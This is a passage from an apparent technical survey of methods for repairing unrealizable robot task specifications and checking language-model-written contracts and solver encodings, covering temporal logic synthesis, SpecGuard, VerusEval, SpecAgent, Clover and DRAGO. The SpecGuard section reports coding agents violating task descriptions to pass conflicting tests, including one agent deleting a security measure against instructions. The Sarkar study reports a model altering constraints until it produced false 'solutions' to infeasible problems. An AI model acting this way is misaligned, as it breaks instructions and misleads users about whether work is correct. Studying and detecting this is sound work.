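| Weaken the restriction and add an assumption | Reach the kitchen and enter the corridor only when it is empty, assuming that it is empty from time to time |
| Add a skill | The original task, for a robot that can now open the terrace door and go around |

Each revised task has a controller that a model checker would accept. For the first one, it would even accept a robot that never moves. Passing the check is therefore no reason to prefer one repair to another. The right choice depends on why the corridor was off limits. The robot can use the corridor when nobody is there if the purpose was to avoid disturbing people, but not if the corridor is a sterile area.

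### Realizable specifications

*Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways a specification can fail. A specification is unsatisfiable if the robot cannot follow it in any environment, as with an order to pick up a red block and never pick anything up. It is unrealizable if the robot might be able to follow it in some environments but fails in at least one environment the specification allows.

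The original corridor task is unsatisfiable on this map. If the robot may enter the corridor when it is empty, the task becomes satisfiable but remains unrealizable, because someone could stand in the corridor forever. The assumption □◇empty rules that out and makes the task realizable.

Specifications for robots often have this form, with assumptions about the environment implying guarantees about the robot:

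assumptions → guarantees

Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2022), in *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks*, describe the test for realizability as a game. In each round the environment moves first and the robot responds. The specification is realizable if the robot has a strategy that, whatever the environment does, either meets the guarantees or makes the assumptions false. A program called a synthesizer searches for such a strategy, which serves as the controller. If none exists, the environment has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy. In the corridor example, the counterstrategy is to keep a person in the corridor.

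Small changes in wording can decide whether the robot wins. If the rule forbids sharing the corridor with a person, and not just entering an occupied corridor, the robot loses again, because someone could walk in when it is halfway across. The robot could also win in an unwelcome way if it could trap a person in the corridor, because the assumption would then be false and the robot would no longer have to reach the kitchen.

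### Tests for a revision

Let φ be the original specification, φ′ the revision, and H the hard constraints, which no revision may give up. Write L(φ) for the set of all runs that satisfy φ. A good revision meets three conditions:

1. φ′ is realizable.
2. φ′ still implies the hard constraints, so L(φ′) ⊆ L(H).
3. Among the revisions that meet the other two conditions, φ′ has the smallest distance d(φ, φ′) from the original.

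Given the hard constraints H, a program can check whether a revised specification is realizable and whether it implies every constraint in H. Both checks are necessary. A specification that no run satisfies implies every hard constraint, so only the realizability check rejects it. Dropping the corridor rule makes the task realizable, but the revision fails the second check if that rule belongs to H.

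If a repair adds an assumption A, the resulting specification A → G guarantees nothing when A turns out to be false, including any hard constraint H that appears only in G. Writing the specification as H ∧ (A → G) requires H whether or not A holds, but may make the task unrealizable again.

Dropping the kitchen passes both of these checks even when the corridor rule is hard. Only distance counts against it, and someone has to define that distance. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026), which deals with control software, likewise evaluates repaired requirements for both correctness and desirability.

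### The minimal revision problem

Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, give an exact definition of distance. They represent the specification as an automaton that follows a run, with a condition on each transition. The corridor task needs two states, s₀ for "kitchen not yet reached" and s₁ for "kitchen reached":

| Transition | Condition |
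|---|---|
| s₀ → s₀ | ¬corridor |
| s₀ → s₁ | kitchen ∧ ¬corridor |
| s₁ → s₁ | ¬corridor |

A run satisfies the specification if it visits s₁ infinitely often. A revision may only delete parts of the specification's conditions, not add states, transitions or alternatives, so every run that satisfied the original also satisfies the revision. The distance between the original and the revision is the number of deleted parts. The minimal revision problem is to find the smallest number of deletions that lets the robot satisfy the revised specification.

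In the corridor example, two different revisions have a distance of 1:

- Deleting ¬corridor from the first transition lets the robot cross the corridor on its way to the kitchen, though it may not enter the corridor again afterward.
- Deleting "kitchen" from the second transition lets the robot stay in the hall and count the task as done.

By this measure the two are equally close to the original, although few people would agree. The definition also excludes the repair that allows an empty corridor, because that repair would need a new condition. Kim and colleagues limit revisions to deletions to stay near the designer's intention and keep the search manageable.

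Even so, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. It is hard because one deletion may open many steps of a route but counts only once, so adding up the deletions needed at each step can overcount the total. Suppose the robot can reach a doorway by deleting condition a, or by deleting b and c, and the rest of the route requires deleting b and c anyway. An ordinary shortest-path search keeps only the first way to the doorway, because it needs fewer deletions there, and ends up with three deletions when two would be enough.

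Kim and colleagues therefore adapt a shortest-path algorithm to approximate the best revision in polynomial time. It found the best revision in most of their tests, but they show that its answer can be worse than the best one by more than any fixed factor.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to notice such a conflict by reading the specification. A system has to put object 2 in location 3 after object 1 is there, and must keep object 1 out of location 3 until object 2 is there. The task is impossible only because the system can move just one object at a time. If it could move both objects in at the same moment, it would satisfy both requirements.

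### Distance as a preference

Counting deletions treats all conditions as equally important. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) lets the user set a penalty for each substitution or omission. In its example, a robot has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. The penalty is 5 for getting the bread from a local bakery, 7 for getting the ice cream from the nearest shop, and 12 for leaving out the ice cream. If the supermarket has neither, the robot should visit both other shops for a total penalty of 12, since leaving out the ice cream would raise the total to 17. A user who dislikes waiting could set the penalties so that the robot leaves out the ice cream instead.

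Such costs have to be ready before the conflict occurs. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, have a language model make the choice when it comes up. Their system translates a spoken-style instruction for a drone into signal temporal logic, a temporal logic with time limits and numerical conditions. If no flight path satisfies the formula, it proceeds as follows:

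1. A solver finds a set of constraints that conflict, from which none can be removed without ending the conflict.
2. Ordinary code traces these constraints back to parts of the formula and moments in the flight.
3. The language model reads the instruction, the formula and the conflict, and chooses whether to relax the timing or the condition on the drone's position.
4. The solver determines how much to relax it, with a penalty for each change. It never relaxes a safety constraint.

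Ping and colleagues argue that the smallest formal change to a specification can miss the user's intention. For example, it might weaken the drone's destination requirement when the user would have accepted a later arrival. The language model can estimate from the instruction's wording whether destination or arrival time matters more, but the solver cannot check that estimate.

### Explaining a conflict to a model

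A system can also use a small conflicting set to answer questions that users are likely to ask. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses language models to discuss planning tasks with people. It answers "Why is the task unsolvable?" with a list of minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that the planner cannot achieve together. It answers "How can I make the task solvable?" with a list of minimal corrections, which are sets of goals to give up. The corridor task has one conflict, which contains both requirements, and two corrections, each of which gives up one requirement.

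A language model may misread a bare list of constraints. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) warns that models can produce factually wrong explanations from a conflicting set, so its method also gives the model the relations between the constraints and a sentence template for each kind.

The explanation matters even more when the model itself wrote the specification. If a solver finds no solution, the problem may really have none, or the model may have added a constraint that the text never stated. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, studied this with 77 scheduling, seating, colouring and similar problems, 14 of them infeasible. A language model translated each problem into logical constraints for a solver. When the solver found no solution, a program reduced the constraints to a minimal conflict:

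1. Start with all the constraints the model wrote.
2. Remove one constraint and run the solver again.
3. If there is still no solution, leave that constraint out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat until each constraint has had its turn.

In one problem with six workers and five days, the minimal conflict consisted of the staffing requirement for the last day and six limits on how much each worker could work. The model found that its staffing requirement was stricter than the one in the text, relaxed it, and obtained a valid roster.

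In the comparison condition, which returned only the solver's message, the weaker of two models kept changing its constraints until it had a "solution" to 11 of the 14 infeasible problems (79%). With the minimal conflict, it did this for one problem (7%). The stronger model never invented a solution in either condition.

The minimal conflict may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt that contained it also included an instruction to leave the constraints unchanged if they matched the text, so that the system could report the problem as infeasible. The comparison prompt lacked this instruction. Overall, the stronger model handled 89.6% of the problems correctly with the solver and conflict-based repair, compared with 98.7% when it reasoned step by step without a solver.

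### Asking the user for an assumption

Boteanu and colleagues built a robot that repairs an unrealizable task by asking a question. The robot, a two-armed Baxter, sorts and stacks coloured cubes on a table. Its procedure has five steps:

1. A trained language component translates the user's instruction into temporal logic, and a synthesizer looks for a controller.
2. If the task is unrealizable, the robot adds what it currently sees to the specification, such as which cubes are present and which bins are open, and tries again.
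3. If that fails, a program extracts the counterstrategy and derives an assumption that would exclude it.
4. The robot turns the assumption into a yes-or-no question.
5. If the user answers yes, the robot adds the assumption and runs the synthesizer again. If the user rejects every assumption, the robot does not start.

When the instruction is to pick up a blue cube, the environment's counterstrategy is to keep the cube out of sight. The assumption □◇(blue cube seen), meaning that the robot will always eventually see the blue cube, rules this out, and the robot asks the user, "Will the blue block remain within reach?" For a red cube under another block, the robot also asks whether the user will remove the block on top.

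The user's answer does not make the assumption true. In the red cube case, the answer is a promise to do part of the job, and the guarantee holds only if the user keeps that promise. Boteanu and colleagues trained and tested the language component on the same 60 instructions, and it interpreted 42 of them completely correctly. They did not test how well people judged the assumptions.

### Adding a skill

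A new or modified skill can make a task possible without weakening the task's requirements. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit describe each skill by the states in which it can start, the states it passes through and the states in which it ends. The states in between matter because a robot setting a table might start and end in safe positions but carry a drink over a laptop on the way.

Pacheck and Kress-Gazit's method alternates between two programs. One searches for a change to the robot's skills that would make the specification realizable, and the other tries to turn that change into a motion. If the motion is physically impossible, that impossibility becomes a new constraint on the search. They demonstrated the method on a Baxter robot and a wheeled robot.

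The search becomes too slow when the environment has many variables. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *INPROVF*, replace it with a language model. INPROVF handles the case where a robot is already working and one of its assumptions fails. In their main example, a robot carries a cup between two tables in a workshop. It must never bring an empty cup into area x₀, and its controller assumes that the cup can only become full or empty while on a table. The cup then becomes empty while the robot is carrying it toward x₀, and none of the robot's skills lets it turn back. INPROVF repairs this as follows:

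1. **Description.** A language model describes the environment and the existing controller in ordinary English.
2. **Proposal.** A second prompt combines these descriptions with the task and the failed assumption, and the model proposes new skills in a fixed format.
3. **Check.** A parser checks the format. Another program adds the new skills to the specification and relaxes the failed assumption, and a synthesizer determines whether the result is realizable.
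4. **Feedback.** If it is not, a program analyses the counterstrategy and returns a short message. The message names either a skill that breaks a safety rule, such as driving into an area where a traffic cone stands, or a goal that the robot can no longer reach.

In the cup example, a skill that returns the robot to where it came from solves the problem. The robot can then put the cup down, wait for someone to fill it and continue.

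Meng and colleagues tested 12 failed assumptions in four settings, with three runs each and up to five rounds per run. They used o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Version | Successful runs | Share of 36 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35 | 97.22% |
| Repeated prompting without feedback from the synthesizer | 26 | 72.22% |
| No English descriptions | 20 | 55.56% |

The version without feedback could also retry, so the gap of nine runs is evidence that the feedback itself helped. The earlier search without a language model took an average of 144 seconds in the smallest setting, compared with 92 seconds for INPROVF. In the three larger settings, the earlier search never finished within the 3,000-second limit. With the limit removed for one case, it ran for more than five hours before running out of memory.

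INPROVF checks only that the new skills would be sufficient if the robot had them. Unlike Pacheck and Kress-Gazit, it does not test whether the robot can carry them out. A movement proposed by a language model could therefore fit the map and pass the check even if the robot cannot perform it.

### Checking a specification against fixed rules

*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, which applies the test L(φ′) ⊆ L(H) to formulas that a language model writes. GPT-4 translates driving directions into temporal logic, and a program converts both the formula and a safety rule into automata. Another program then searches for a run that satisfies the formula but breaks the rule. If it finds one, a second instance of the model explains the counterexample and suggests a change, and the first instance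 rewrites the formula.

Of 50 first translations, 49 broke the safety rule. The reported violation rate after revision was 0% because the system outputs only formulas that pass the check. It produced a formula for 36 of the 50 tasks and gave up on the other 14 after 25 rounds or a tool failure.

The main example in the paper shows what a revision can lose. The directions begin with "go straight for 200 meters", which the first formula expressed as ◇straight_200m. In the accepted formula, this part has become

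location_start → (◇straight_200m ∨ □¬straight_200m)

The car must either go straight for 200 meters at some point or never do so. Every possible run satisfies this, so the instruction no longer constrains the car.

The safety rule has a fault of its own. As printed, it has the form

□(turning pattern) → □(straight_1km ∧ arrive_destination)

A car that breaks the turning pattern makes the left side false and so satisfies the rule. A car that keeps to the pattern satisfies the rule only if it is at its destination at every moment, including the start. The accepted formula does not imply this rule, because a car that never turns, never drives any of the listed stretches and never arrives can satisfy the formula but breaks the rule. Either the printed formulas differ from the ones the tools compared, or the conversion between tools changed their meaning. In both cases, the 0% gives little assurance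 about the car's behaviour.

### Naming the impossible part

In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) check whether a vehicle can carry out a command before it tries. A language model first translates the command into signal temporal logic. A feasibility filter then splits the formula into the parts that "and" joins. For each part, it computes the set of starting positions from which the vehicle could satisfy it, given the vehicle's speed and the obstacles on the map. If the actual starting position is outside the set for any part, the filter rejects the command and passes the impossible part to the language model, which explains the problem to the operator.

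In one test, the researchers deliberately required a drone to be in goal area g₂ and region r₁ at the same time, although the two are far apart. The filter identified this requirement as the only impossible part of the command, and the language model suggested visiting the two areas separately or dropping one of them.

In another test, a school bus had to visit three stops between 8:30 and 9:00, but one stop lay behind a school zone that was closed until 9:00. GPT-4o judged the mission feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 judged it possibly feasible. The filter correctly rejected all three models' formulas. This was a single scenario, and all three models are now old.

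Splitting the formula can cause errors in both directions. "Stay out of area t₁ until you reach g₁" becomes the stricter "never enter t₁, and reach g₁", so the filter may reject a feasible mission that passes through t₁ after reaching g₁. The filter can also accept an impossible mission because, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, two parts may each be feasible alone but not together. In the corridor task, the robot can reach the kitchen or stay out of the corridor, but not both. The filter would accept each part unless the map already marked the corridor as an obstacle.

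### SpecGuard: conflicts between a description and its tests

Programming tasks can contain the same kind of contradiction. A coding agent usually receives a description of what to change and a set of tests, and the two may conflict because of a mistake or because someone tampered with the tests. The agent may then violate the description to pass the tests. In one case, an agent deleted a security measure despite an instruction in the description to keep it.

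*SpecGuard* looks for such conflicts before the agent starts. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, treat the description as correct and the tests as possibly wrong, so they settle in advance which side should give way. The system uses the proof assistant Lean and works in four steps:

1. **Specification.** A language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests. It writes a Lean function that computes the intended output for any input. If it could see the tests, it might copy their errors.
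2. **Tests.** A separate agent, running on the same model, translates each test into Lean. It records the situation and the result the test demands, without judging whether that result is right.
3. **Connector.** A third agent writes a connector, which converts each test's situation into an input for the specification and compares the specification's output with the demanded result. It must build the input without using the demanded result. If the specification does not cover the situation, the connector marks the test as unsupported.
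4. **Certificate.** Ordinary code combines the three parts into a theorem, which states that the specification covers every test and fails at least one. Lean proves it by running the computation.

One task concerns a function in Django, a Python web framework, that should print years with four digits. The altered test requires "001" for the year 1. The specification pads the number with zeros and returns "0001". The connector finds that the two results differ, and Lean certifies the conflict.

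The intended conclusion is that no implementation f can satisfy both sides:

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

Lean checks a narrower theorem about a single function, the generated specification. The general statement follows because the specification gives exactly one output for each input, so any implementation that agrees with it fails the same test. But a description may allow several outputs for the same input. If the model picks one of them and the test requires another, Lean can certify a conflict between the description and the test when there is none.

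### How well SpecGuard finds conflicts

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in Python projects, to contradict the task descriptions. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge each task directly and took the majority of five answers. A miss is a conflict that the method did not report. They counted false positives on the same tasks with their original tests.

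| Method | Detected | Certified by Lean | Missed | Inconclusive | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Direct judgement, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

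With the same model, SpecGuard missed 8.1% of the conflicts and the direct judgement missed 39.8%. SpecGuard detected slightly fewer conflicts, but it answered "inconclusive" on about a third of the tasks, which does not count as a miss, while the direct judgement never did. An inconclusive answer is more useful than a false all-clear if someone then looks at the task. Holding back the inconclusive tasks along with those flagged as conflicting would catch about 92% of the conflicts, but it would also hold back about 24% of the tasks that have nothing wrong with them.

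False positives matter more when conflicts are rare. If 50 of 1,000 tasks had a conflict, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol would flag about 29 of those 50 and about 57 of the 950 sound tasks. The direct judgement would flag about 30 tasks with a conflict and about 22 sound ones.

SpecGuard's main advantage is that people can inspect and recheck each certificate without trusting the model's verdict. Lean adds little to finding the conflicts. In another comparison, the researchers replaced the Lean specification with a Python program and ran the tests on it. The Python version detected 74.8% of the conflicts, and SpecGuard detected 73.9%. Both methods received the original and the altered tests, which makes the disputed point easier to identify.

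### What the certificates are worth

A certificate's reliability depends on the three parts that the language model wrote. A Lean expert examined 60 certificates, 15 from each model, all from tasks with a real conflict. The expert judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 certificates from the two Claude models were judged faithful, and 4 of the 6 spurious ones came from Kimi K3.

In one spurious case, the altered test required an error where the description required a file to be saved. The specification could not represent an error, so the connector returned "fails" without reading what the test required, as it would have for any test. The verdict was correct and Lean's proof was valid, but the proof was unrelated to the conflict between the test and the description.

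Most wrong verdicts also came from the connector. Of 99 that the researchers examined, 69% were due to the connector, 20% to the specification, 8% to the translation of the tests, and none to Lean's proof checking.

In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned something that the description does not mention, so no conflict between them should be provable. For example, one description was about joining matrices, while the altered test was about multiplying them, and SpecGuard correctly answered "inconclusive". But with GPT-5.6 Sol, it certified a conflict in 32.0% of runs on these 51 tasks, or about 16 tasks per run. The specifications in those cases must have included behaviour that the model took from the existing code or supplied itself. These cases make up about 9% of the certificates produced with that model, and the table counts every certificate as a success.

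Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 conflicts that arose naturally in Python projects on GitHub in 2026. They searched for phrases such as "wrong assertion" and confirmed each case by hand. SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol reported a conflict in nine cases, eight of them with a Lean certificate. It was inconclusive on twelve and wrongly found no conflict in one. The 41% detection rate is lower than the 57.0% on the artificial conflicts, but 22 cases are too few to establish a difference. Developers had already noticed all these conflicts, so the test does not measure how well SpecGuard finds ones that people overlook.

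## Whether an accepted specification says what was meant

Lean had checked every certificate in the SpecGuard audit, including the six that an expert judged spurious. The same problem arises whenever a language model writes both a program's contract and its code. A verifier that accepts the program has proved {P} C {Q}, which means that the code C meets the contract given by precondition P and postcondition Q. Because the model wrote all three, the proof shows only that the model's code meets the model's own contract, which may not say what was meant.

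*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `min_sublist`, which takes a nonempty collection S of lists and should return a shortest one. The generated contract requires the returned list r to be as short as the shortest list in S, but it does not require r to be in S. If S contains [1, 2] and [3], the contract allows the function to return [9].

Verus accepted the program, but under the same contract it would also accept code that returns a list of nines of the right length. The contract guarantees only the length of the result to any other program that relies on it.

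### Vacuous, too weak and too strong

In the extreme case, an accepted contract is vacuous. If the precondition P can never be true, the contract allows no inputs, so no program can violate it. If the postcondition Q is always true, every output is acceptable. VerusEval uses Verus to try to prove that P is equivalent to "false" or that Q is equivalent to "true", and a successful proof of either establishes that the contract is vacuous.

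The contract for `min_sublist` is not vacuous, since it does rule out lists of the wrong length. To find gaps like this one, VerusEval compares the generated contract (P, Q) with a reference contract (P₀, Q₀) that comes with the task. Verus tries to prove four implications:

| Implication | Meaning | If it does not hold, the generated contract is |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | Every input the reference allows is allowed | Too weak, because it excludes valid inputs |
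| Q ⇒ Q₀ | Every output the reference forbids is forbidden | Too weak, because it permits wrong outputs |
| P ⇒ P₀ | Every input the reference excludes is excluded | Too strong, because it covers extra inputs |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | Every output the reference permits is permitted | Too strong, because it guarantees more |

A stricter precondition weakens the whole contract, because the program's guarantee then covers fewer inputs. If all four implications hold, the two contracts are equivalent. For `min_sublist`, only Q ⇒ Q₀ fails, and the output [9] is the counterexample.

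Verus may fail to prove an implication that is true. The comparison of postconditions also ignores the preconditions, so it can fail because of inputs that neither contract allows. Suppose both contracts require x > 0, and one guarantees that the result is x while the other guarantees that it is |x|. The contracts agree on every allowed input, but neither postcondition implies the other because they differ at x = −1. Wang and colleagues accept this imprecision because each failure then points to a single clause of the contract.

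### How many verified contracts match their references

Wang and colleagues ran four systems for writing verified Rust programs on 762 tasks, using five language models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The 18 combinations they tested produced 13,716 files, each with code, a contract and a proof. Verus accepted 7,134 of them, and 7,081 of these contained the function the task asked for.

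The researchers checked these 7,081 files with the test for vacuity, the four implications and a set of test cases. A contract should accept a valid input with its correct output, reject the same input with a wrong output, and exclude invalid inputs. For `min_sublist`, the wrong output [9] would expose the missing requirement, but [1, 2] would not, because the contract already rejects it as too long.

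| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three checks | 2,995 | 42.3% |
| Flagged by at least one check | 3,790 | 53.5% |
| Not flagged, but at least one check incomplete | 296 | 4.2% |

Not every flag marks a real fault. The researchers had a concrete counterexample or a proof that the contract was vacuous for 44.7% of the flagged files, or about 24% of all accepted files. Nearly all the other flags rest only on failed proof attempts. Verus proved 46.8% of the accepted contracts equivalent to their references, which leaves a little under 30% undecided. More contracts were proved equivalent than passed all three checks (42.3%), mainly because some equivalent contracts had test cases that Verus could not settle.

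The models were GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and two from DeepSeek. All are weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

Counting accepted programs can also rank systems in the wrong order. With GPT-4o and worked examples, AutoVerus got 77.0% of tasks past the verifier and StarVerus got 73.4%. However, 12.6% of the AutoVerus contracts had a postcondition that was provably always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. AutoVerus was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its designers built it to prove contracts that people supply, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to write its own.

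### What test cases miss

The test cases rejected 1,672 of the accepted files (23.6%). Another 4,749 passed every available case, but Verus could prove only 3,000 of those (63.2%) equivalent to their references.

To find out which faults the tests miss, the researchers took contracts that matched their references and changed each one in a known direction. They kept 943 altered contracts that Verus still accepted:

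| Change to the contract | Detected by the tests |
|---|---|
| Precondition excludes some valid inputs | 391 of 394 |
| Precondition allows some invalid inputs | 46 of 62 |
| Postcondition permits some wrong outputs | 334 of 415 |
| Postcondition guarantees more than the reference | 0 of 72 |

Some of these misses came from poorly chosen test cases. In one task, the altered contract no longer required N > 0, but it still excluded every invalid input in the tests because each one also broke the requirement that the array a have length N. A better set would include an invalid input that breaks only N > 0.

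More test cases of the same kind would not have caught the 72 contracts with extra guarantees. The expected outputs come from running the reference program, which Verus had already proved to satisfy the stronger postcondition. Suppose the task is to find any position of x in an array, but the contract requires the first. If the reference program returns the first position, every test will pass.

### Faults in the reference contracts

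Most of the mismatches were in this direction. Of the 3,765 contracts with at least one unproved implication, 1,599 failed only where failure suggests that the contract is too strong, and 599 failed only where it suggests that the contract is too weak. When a contract seems too strong, the model may have demanded something the task leaves open, or the reference may omit something the task requires.

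The reference for the task `min_array`, which asks for the smallest element of an array, was faulty. Its contract did not require the result to be an element of the array, much like the generated contract for `min_sublist`. According to a comment in the file, the omission came from a translation from Dafny. All 11 accepted programs for this task, from five models, included the missing requirement and had therefore failed the comparison. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were provably equivalent to it. The last failed only because the comparison does not assume that the array is nonempty.

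The researchers used signs like this agreement between models to select 61 of the 762 references for review. Two judges examined each one, and an expert settled the labels. They found 36 suspect contracts:

- 20 lacked a guarantee.
- 7 contained an incorrect condition.
- 6 were vacuous.
- 3 concerned a property that a Verus contract cannot express.

The share of 36 in 61 is a poor estimate for the whole collection, because the researchers chose references that already looked doubtful. But even if all the others are fine, nearly 5% of the references are suspect. The judges compared each reference with its program rather than with the original task, so Wang and colleagues call these candidate defects.

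### Probing a contract without a reference

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference contract. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAgent*, use a probe that needs none. SpecAgent writes contracts and loop invariants for existing C programs. Once Frama-C has accepted them, the probe calls the function f twice with the same input and asks Frama-C to prove that the results are equal:

m := f(x); n := f(x); assert m = n

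Frama-C has to prove this from the contract alone, without using the function's code. If the proof succeeds, the contract allows exactly one return value for each input.

The `Find` method from the first section would pass the probe, because its three postconditions allow only one value of `i`. Without the third postcondition, one call could return the position of `x` and the other could return the array's length, so the proof would fail. The probe would also flag the contract for `min_sublist`, since one call could return [3] and the other [9].

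However, a correct contract for `min_sublist` would also fail the probe. If S contains [3] and [4], both are shortest, and the task allows either. A failed probe therefore indicates a fault only if the task has a single right answer. The probe also checks only the return value, so it would not detect a contract that leaves changes to memory unspecified.

In SpecAgent, a language model acting as critic reads the probe's result along with the program and its contract. The critic can accept the contract, send it back for local improvements or restart planning for all the contracts. A restart can be necessary because a weak contract for one function may block the proof of another function that calls it.

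The researchers tested this on 50 programs from 14 real projects, averaging 456 lines. Precision is the share of generated annotations that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference annotations that the generated ones cover:

| Version | Precision, DeepSeek-V4 | Recall, DeepSeek-V4 | Precision, GPT-5 | Recall, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the critic | 94.8% | 82.1% | 94.3% | 76.2% |
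| With the critic | 96.8% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 82.8% |

The critic raised recall by almost seven points with both models, as one would expect from a step that looks for missing guarantees. The experiment removed the whole critic, so the probe's own contribution is unknown. For comparison, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6, reached 96.1% precision and 82.4% recall.

SpecAgent derives its contracts from the code, so they describe what the program does, including its mistakes. If a shop's program deducts 20% when the owner wanted 10%, the strongest possible contract guarantees a deduction of 20%. Frama-C would accept it and the probe would pass. Finding this mistake requires a second source of information about what the owner wanted.

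### Comparing code, contract and description

The natural second source is a description in ordinary language. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Clover*, an early system built on GPT-4, checked whether a program, its contract and its description agree with one another. Clover takes each of the three in turn, has GPT-4 reconstruct each of the other two from it, and compares the result with the original. The exception is the step from code to contract, where the verifier can do the check directly:

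| From | To | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Contract | Dafny verifies the code against the contract |
| Contract | Code | Both programs run on five test inputs |
| Description | Contract | Dafny tries to prove the two contracts equivalent |
| Contract | Description | GPT-4 judges whether the descriptions match |
| Description | Code | Both programs run on five test inputs |
| Code | Description | GPT-4 judges whether the descriptions match |

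The program passes only if all six checks succeed. The step from description to contract would probably have caught the fault in `min_sublist`. GPT-4 would read that the function returns a shortest list from S and write a contract requiring the result to be in S, which Dafny could not prove equivalent to the weaker original.

Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook-style Dafny programs and four incorrect variants of each, all of which Dafny alone would accept. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) when each check ran once, and 52 (87%) when each check ran ten times and needed to succeed only once. It rejected all 240 incorrect variants in both conditions.

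The step from description to contract was the most effective check. It rejected all 60 variants by itself when only the contract was too weak, but only half of them over ten runs when the description was too vague in the same way. The other checks caught the rest. GPT-4 was lenient when comparing descriptions and often overlooked missing information.

Clover can also select among repeated attempts. When GPT-4 wrote both the code and the contract from the description, its first attempt was correct for 24 of the 60 tasks, and at least one of 20 attempts was correct for 41. Clover accepted a correct attempt for 39 of those 41 tasks and never accepted an incorrect one. With a weak check, the share of wrong but accepted results grows over many retries, but Clover avoided this problem on these small programs.

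Clover also found real errors in a collection of 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated from Python. It rejected nine of the 33 programs within its scope. Six of the nine were faulty, five because the description contradicted the precondition and one because the postcondition was too weak.

The method requires a description precise enough to determine a single result for every input, and few requests are that precise. It also cannot detect a misunderstanding shared by the code, the contract and the description, which can happen when a language model misreads a request and then writes all three. Sun and colleagues left out variants with faults in all three and noted only that a consistent set of changes would amount to a correct program for a different task.

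### DRAGO: keeping only revisions that reduce diagnosed faults

Faulty specifications must be repaired as well as detected, but a language model that attempts repairs can also damage correct specifications. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, studied this with specifications that a model translates from English for a solver. They used logic problems for Z3, planning problems in PDDL, and scheduling and similar problems in MiniZinc, a language for constraints.

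A wrong translation usually runs without an error message. In one count of first attempts by two Claude models, 1,230 of 1,495 wrong translations (82%) ran normally but gave a wrong result.

A common remedy is to have the model criticise its own translation. On the logic problems, this criticism found fault with every wrong translation, but also with 90.6% of the correct ones. The system DRAGO replaces it with fixed checks in ordinary code:

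1. A language model writes a specification p, and the solver runs it.
2. The code checks p and lists the faults it finds, each with its evidence and a suggested repair.
3. The code adds up the weights of the serious faults to give a total w(p). If the total is zero, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise the model reads the list and proposes a revision q.
5. The code runs and checks q. If q passes the acceptance rule, it replaces p and the loop continues. If not, p stays and the loop stops.

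Some checks examine only the specification, for example whether it uses the names and types the problem defines. Others compare it with the English text, for example to see whether it declares as many objects as the text mentions. A third group reruns the solver on altered versions of the specification to locate a fault.

In one problem, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The model's translation had no solution, and the solver reported only that. DRAGO removed one block of constraints at a time and found that the puzzle became solvable only without the rule that the boat changes sides at every crossing. The translation had eight crossings, and an even number of crossings returns the boat to its starting side, so it could not end on the far side. With this information, the model reduced the crossings to seven, and the solver found a correct solution.

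The acceptance rule has three parts:

- The revision q must parse and run, and must keep the required names and format.
- The weight of its faults must be lower: w(q) < w(p).
- It must not make the problem easier to get there. A revised planning problem, for example, may not have fewer goal conditions than the original.

The second part prevents the loop from returning to an earlier specification, because each accepted revision has a lower weight than the one before. The weights fall in whole steps and cannot go below zero, so the loop must end. This guarantee mattered little in the experiments, which allowed only one round of repair for faults in meaning.

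The rule does not guarantee a correct specification, because the weight counts only the faults that the checks can find. In one logic problem, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types, so he must be the sixth type, an ocellated turkey. The model's translation included the fact that every turkey of each type is a wild turkey, but omitted the fact that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six types. Without it, Z3 could not derive the conclusion, so the system answered "uncertain". The checks did not find the omission because every statement in the translation was true.

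### How much DRAGO breaks and repairs

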